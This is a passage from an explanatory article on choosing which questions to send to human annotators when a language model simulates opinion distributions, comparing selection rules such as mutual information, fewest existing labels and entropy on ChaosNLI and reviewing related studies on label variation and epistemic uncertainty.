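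*How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?* (2026) defines *equivalent sample size* differently, as the amount of human data a standard algorithm would need to train on to predict as well as the language model. This counts examples across a whole subject, so a developer can't add it to the number of answers on one question.

To compare ways of choosing items, Lail sent a tenth of the pairs, 311 in all, to the simulated annotators and added up the reduction in error:

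| Pairs sent first | Error removed | Advantage over entropy, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Highest ignorance (mutual information) | 15.0 | 6.8 (1.7 to 11.9) |
| Fewest existing labels | 14.3 | 6.1 (0.0 to 12.4) |
| Largest expected fall in squared error | 12.7 | 4.5 (−2.2 to 9.4) |
| Largest expected squared error | 12.1 | 3.9 (−1.7 to 10.7) |
| Random choice | 8.3 | 0.1 (−5.5 to 5.6) |
| Highest entropy of the judge's prediction | 8.2 | – |
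| Lowest stated confidence | 8.1 | −0.1 (−5.8 to 5.1) |
| Highest entropy after adding the labels | 6.9 | −1.2 (−6.0 to 3.3) |

Ranking by ignorance removed 83% more error than ranking by entropy, but entropy was a weak baseline that did no better than random choice. The gain per pair was also small. Ranking by ignorance reduced error by 15.0 over 311 pairs, which corresponds to correcting the predicted labels of about 2.4% of people on each pair, compared with 1.3% for entropy.

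The comparison Lail planned in advance, shown in the third row, was inconclusive. The 6.8-point advantage came from an exploratory comparison of several rules, so its interval is weaker evidence than it looks. The advantage grew to 12.8 points when a fifth of the pairs went to annotators, but results were inconclusive when a smaller share did.

More importantly, counting labels did almost as well as the whole statistical model. The difference between the top two rows is 0.7, with an interval from −6.3 to 7.1. Since trust was nearly the same for every pair, the estimate of ignorance differed from total uncertainty mainly because some pairs had more labels than others. Lail acknowledges that the experiment really tested only this part of the method.

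That part would be little help to a developer with thousands of new questions and no human answers. Every label count would be zero, so the fewest-labels rule couldn't choose between questions. If trust were also the same for every prediction, ranking by ignorance would be almost the same as ranking by entropy. The method can help here only if it can learn which predictions deserve less trust, and the ChaosNLI test provides almost no evidence that it can. The test also used crowdworkers, so it provides no direct evidence about expert pools.

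### Other ways to choose what people label

It is unsurprising that the fewest-labels rule works, because later labels on an item usually add less. Wen, Zhang and Tan (2026), in *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting*, measured this on three sets of dialogue labelled for emotion. They predicted one annotator's label after seeing none, one or two labels from the others. The second label improved the prediction only 32% to 38% as much as the first. They also predicted how annotators would label the next turn in the conversation. On that task, choosing which turns got extra labels worked better than spreading the labels evenly for two of the datasets, but not for the third.

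*Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) recommends sending more annotators to the items most likely to divide people and fewer to those with a strong consensus. A divided population takes more people to measure, so this makes sense even though it sounds like the opposite of Lail's advice. For a standard error of 10 percentage points, a developer needs 25 answers if people are evenly split and nine if they split 90 to 10.

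The variance formula accounts for both disagreement, which raises the numerator, and existing evidence, which raises the denominator. To minimize total squared error, the evenly split item should end up with about five labels for every three on the 90-to-10 item. It is a mistake to keep sending the evenly split item to people once its share is well known.

The right number of labels also depends on what the developer wants to learn. Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, trained models on different numbers of ChaosNLI labels per pair. About ten labels gave most of the improvement in matching the human shares, but learning to identify which pairs divide people took 20 to 50.

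Gruber, Alber and colleagues (2025) argue in *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* that choosing items to label by entropy is unsuitable when disagreement is real. They describe an alternative by Baumler and colleagues, who train one model to predict how much annotators will disagree and send people the items where that prediction differs most from the main model's entropy. On the split question, both numbers should be high, so nobody would ask it again. On the unanimous question, predicted disagreement should be zero and the model's entropy high, so it would go to people. But this works only if the disagreement predictor is right about unfamiliar questions, where it may be as unreliable as the main model.

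Choosing which items people should label is harder when the labels will be used to retrain the model. Lail measured the improvement on the items that people labelled. A developer who retrains a simulator also cares about its predictions on all the other questions, and the item where the model's own uncertainty is greatest may be so unusual that its label does little to improve those predictions.

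Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, tested this using images with repeated human labels. For each image, they calculated the model's regret, which is its error beyond that of the best possible prediction, and chose the images with the highest regret for labelling. Even with this perfect measure of ignorance, the retrained models were generally worse than those trained on images chosen by ordinary scores such as entropy. Khorasani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Loss Curve*, however, found that selecting by true ignorance made learning more efficient on synthetic images. But those images were rarely ambiguous. A perfect classifier would have been wrong on 0.23% of them in one dataset and 4% in the other, so the result may not carry over to questions of opinion.

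BALD can also fail badly when a developer selects many items at once. In the collapse mentioned earlier, from *Uncertainty Decomposition via Cyclical SG-MCMC and Soft-label Learning for Subjective NLP*, the emotion classifier's accuracy was 8% to 30% with BALD, compared with about 46% when items were chosen by entropy or at random. BALD picked 500 comments per round with nothing to keep them varied, and the paper attributes the collapse to its picks being concentrated on rare emotions.

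### The dataset that would test trust

Testing the rest of Lail's method requires a dataset with many human answers to each question, and questions on which the judge's knowledge varies widely. Lail knows of no public dataset with both, and wants anyone running a new test to name the fewest-labels rule as the main competitor before the results are available.

Paplhám and colleagues report a similar gap for images. On most of their datasets, total error and regret ranked the images similarly, so separating disagreement from ignorance brought no benefit. On two datasets where the rankings clearly differed, combining a method's two estimates came only 4% and 9% closer to the best possible result than using the better estimate alone.

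For a panel, the questions could include old survey items, recent events, new slang and practices that no pollster has asked about. Each question should start with the same number of visible answers, so that counting labels is no better than choosing at random. Any advantage over entropy would then have to come from the learned trust.

Such a test could require fewer answers than it seems to. Estimating the true share for each of 1,000 questions from 100 answers each would take 100,000 answers, at least five times as many as OpenAI's panel produced. But the developer can compare selection rules without knowing the true shares. For each question, the developer can hold back one person's answer, coded as 1 or 0, and compare its squared distance from the prediction before and after the new labels arrive. Disagreement adds the same amount to both distances on average, so it cancels out when one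 is subtracted from the other. The average difference over many questions is the amount by which the new labels reduced the squared error.
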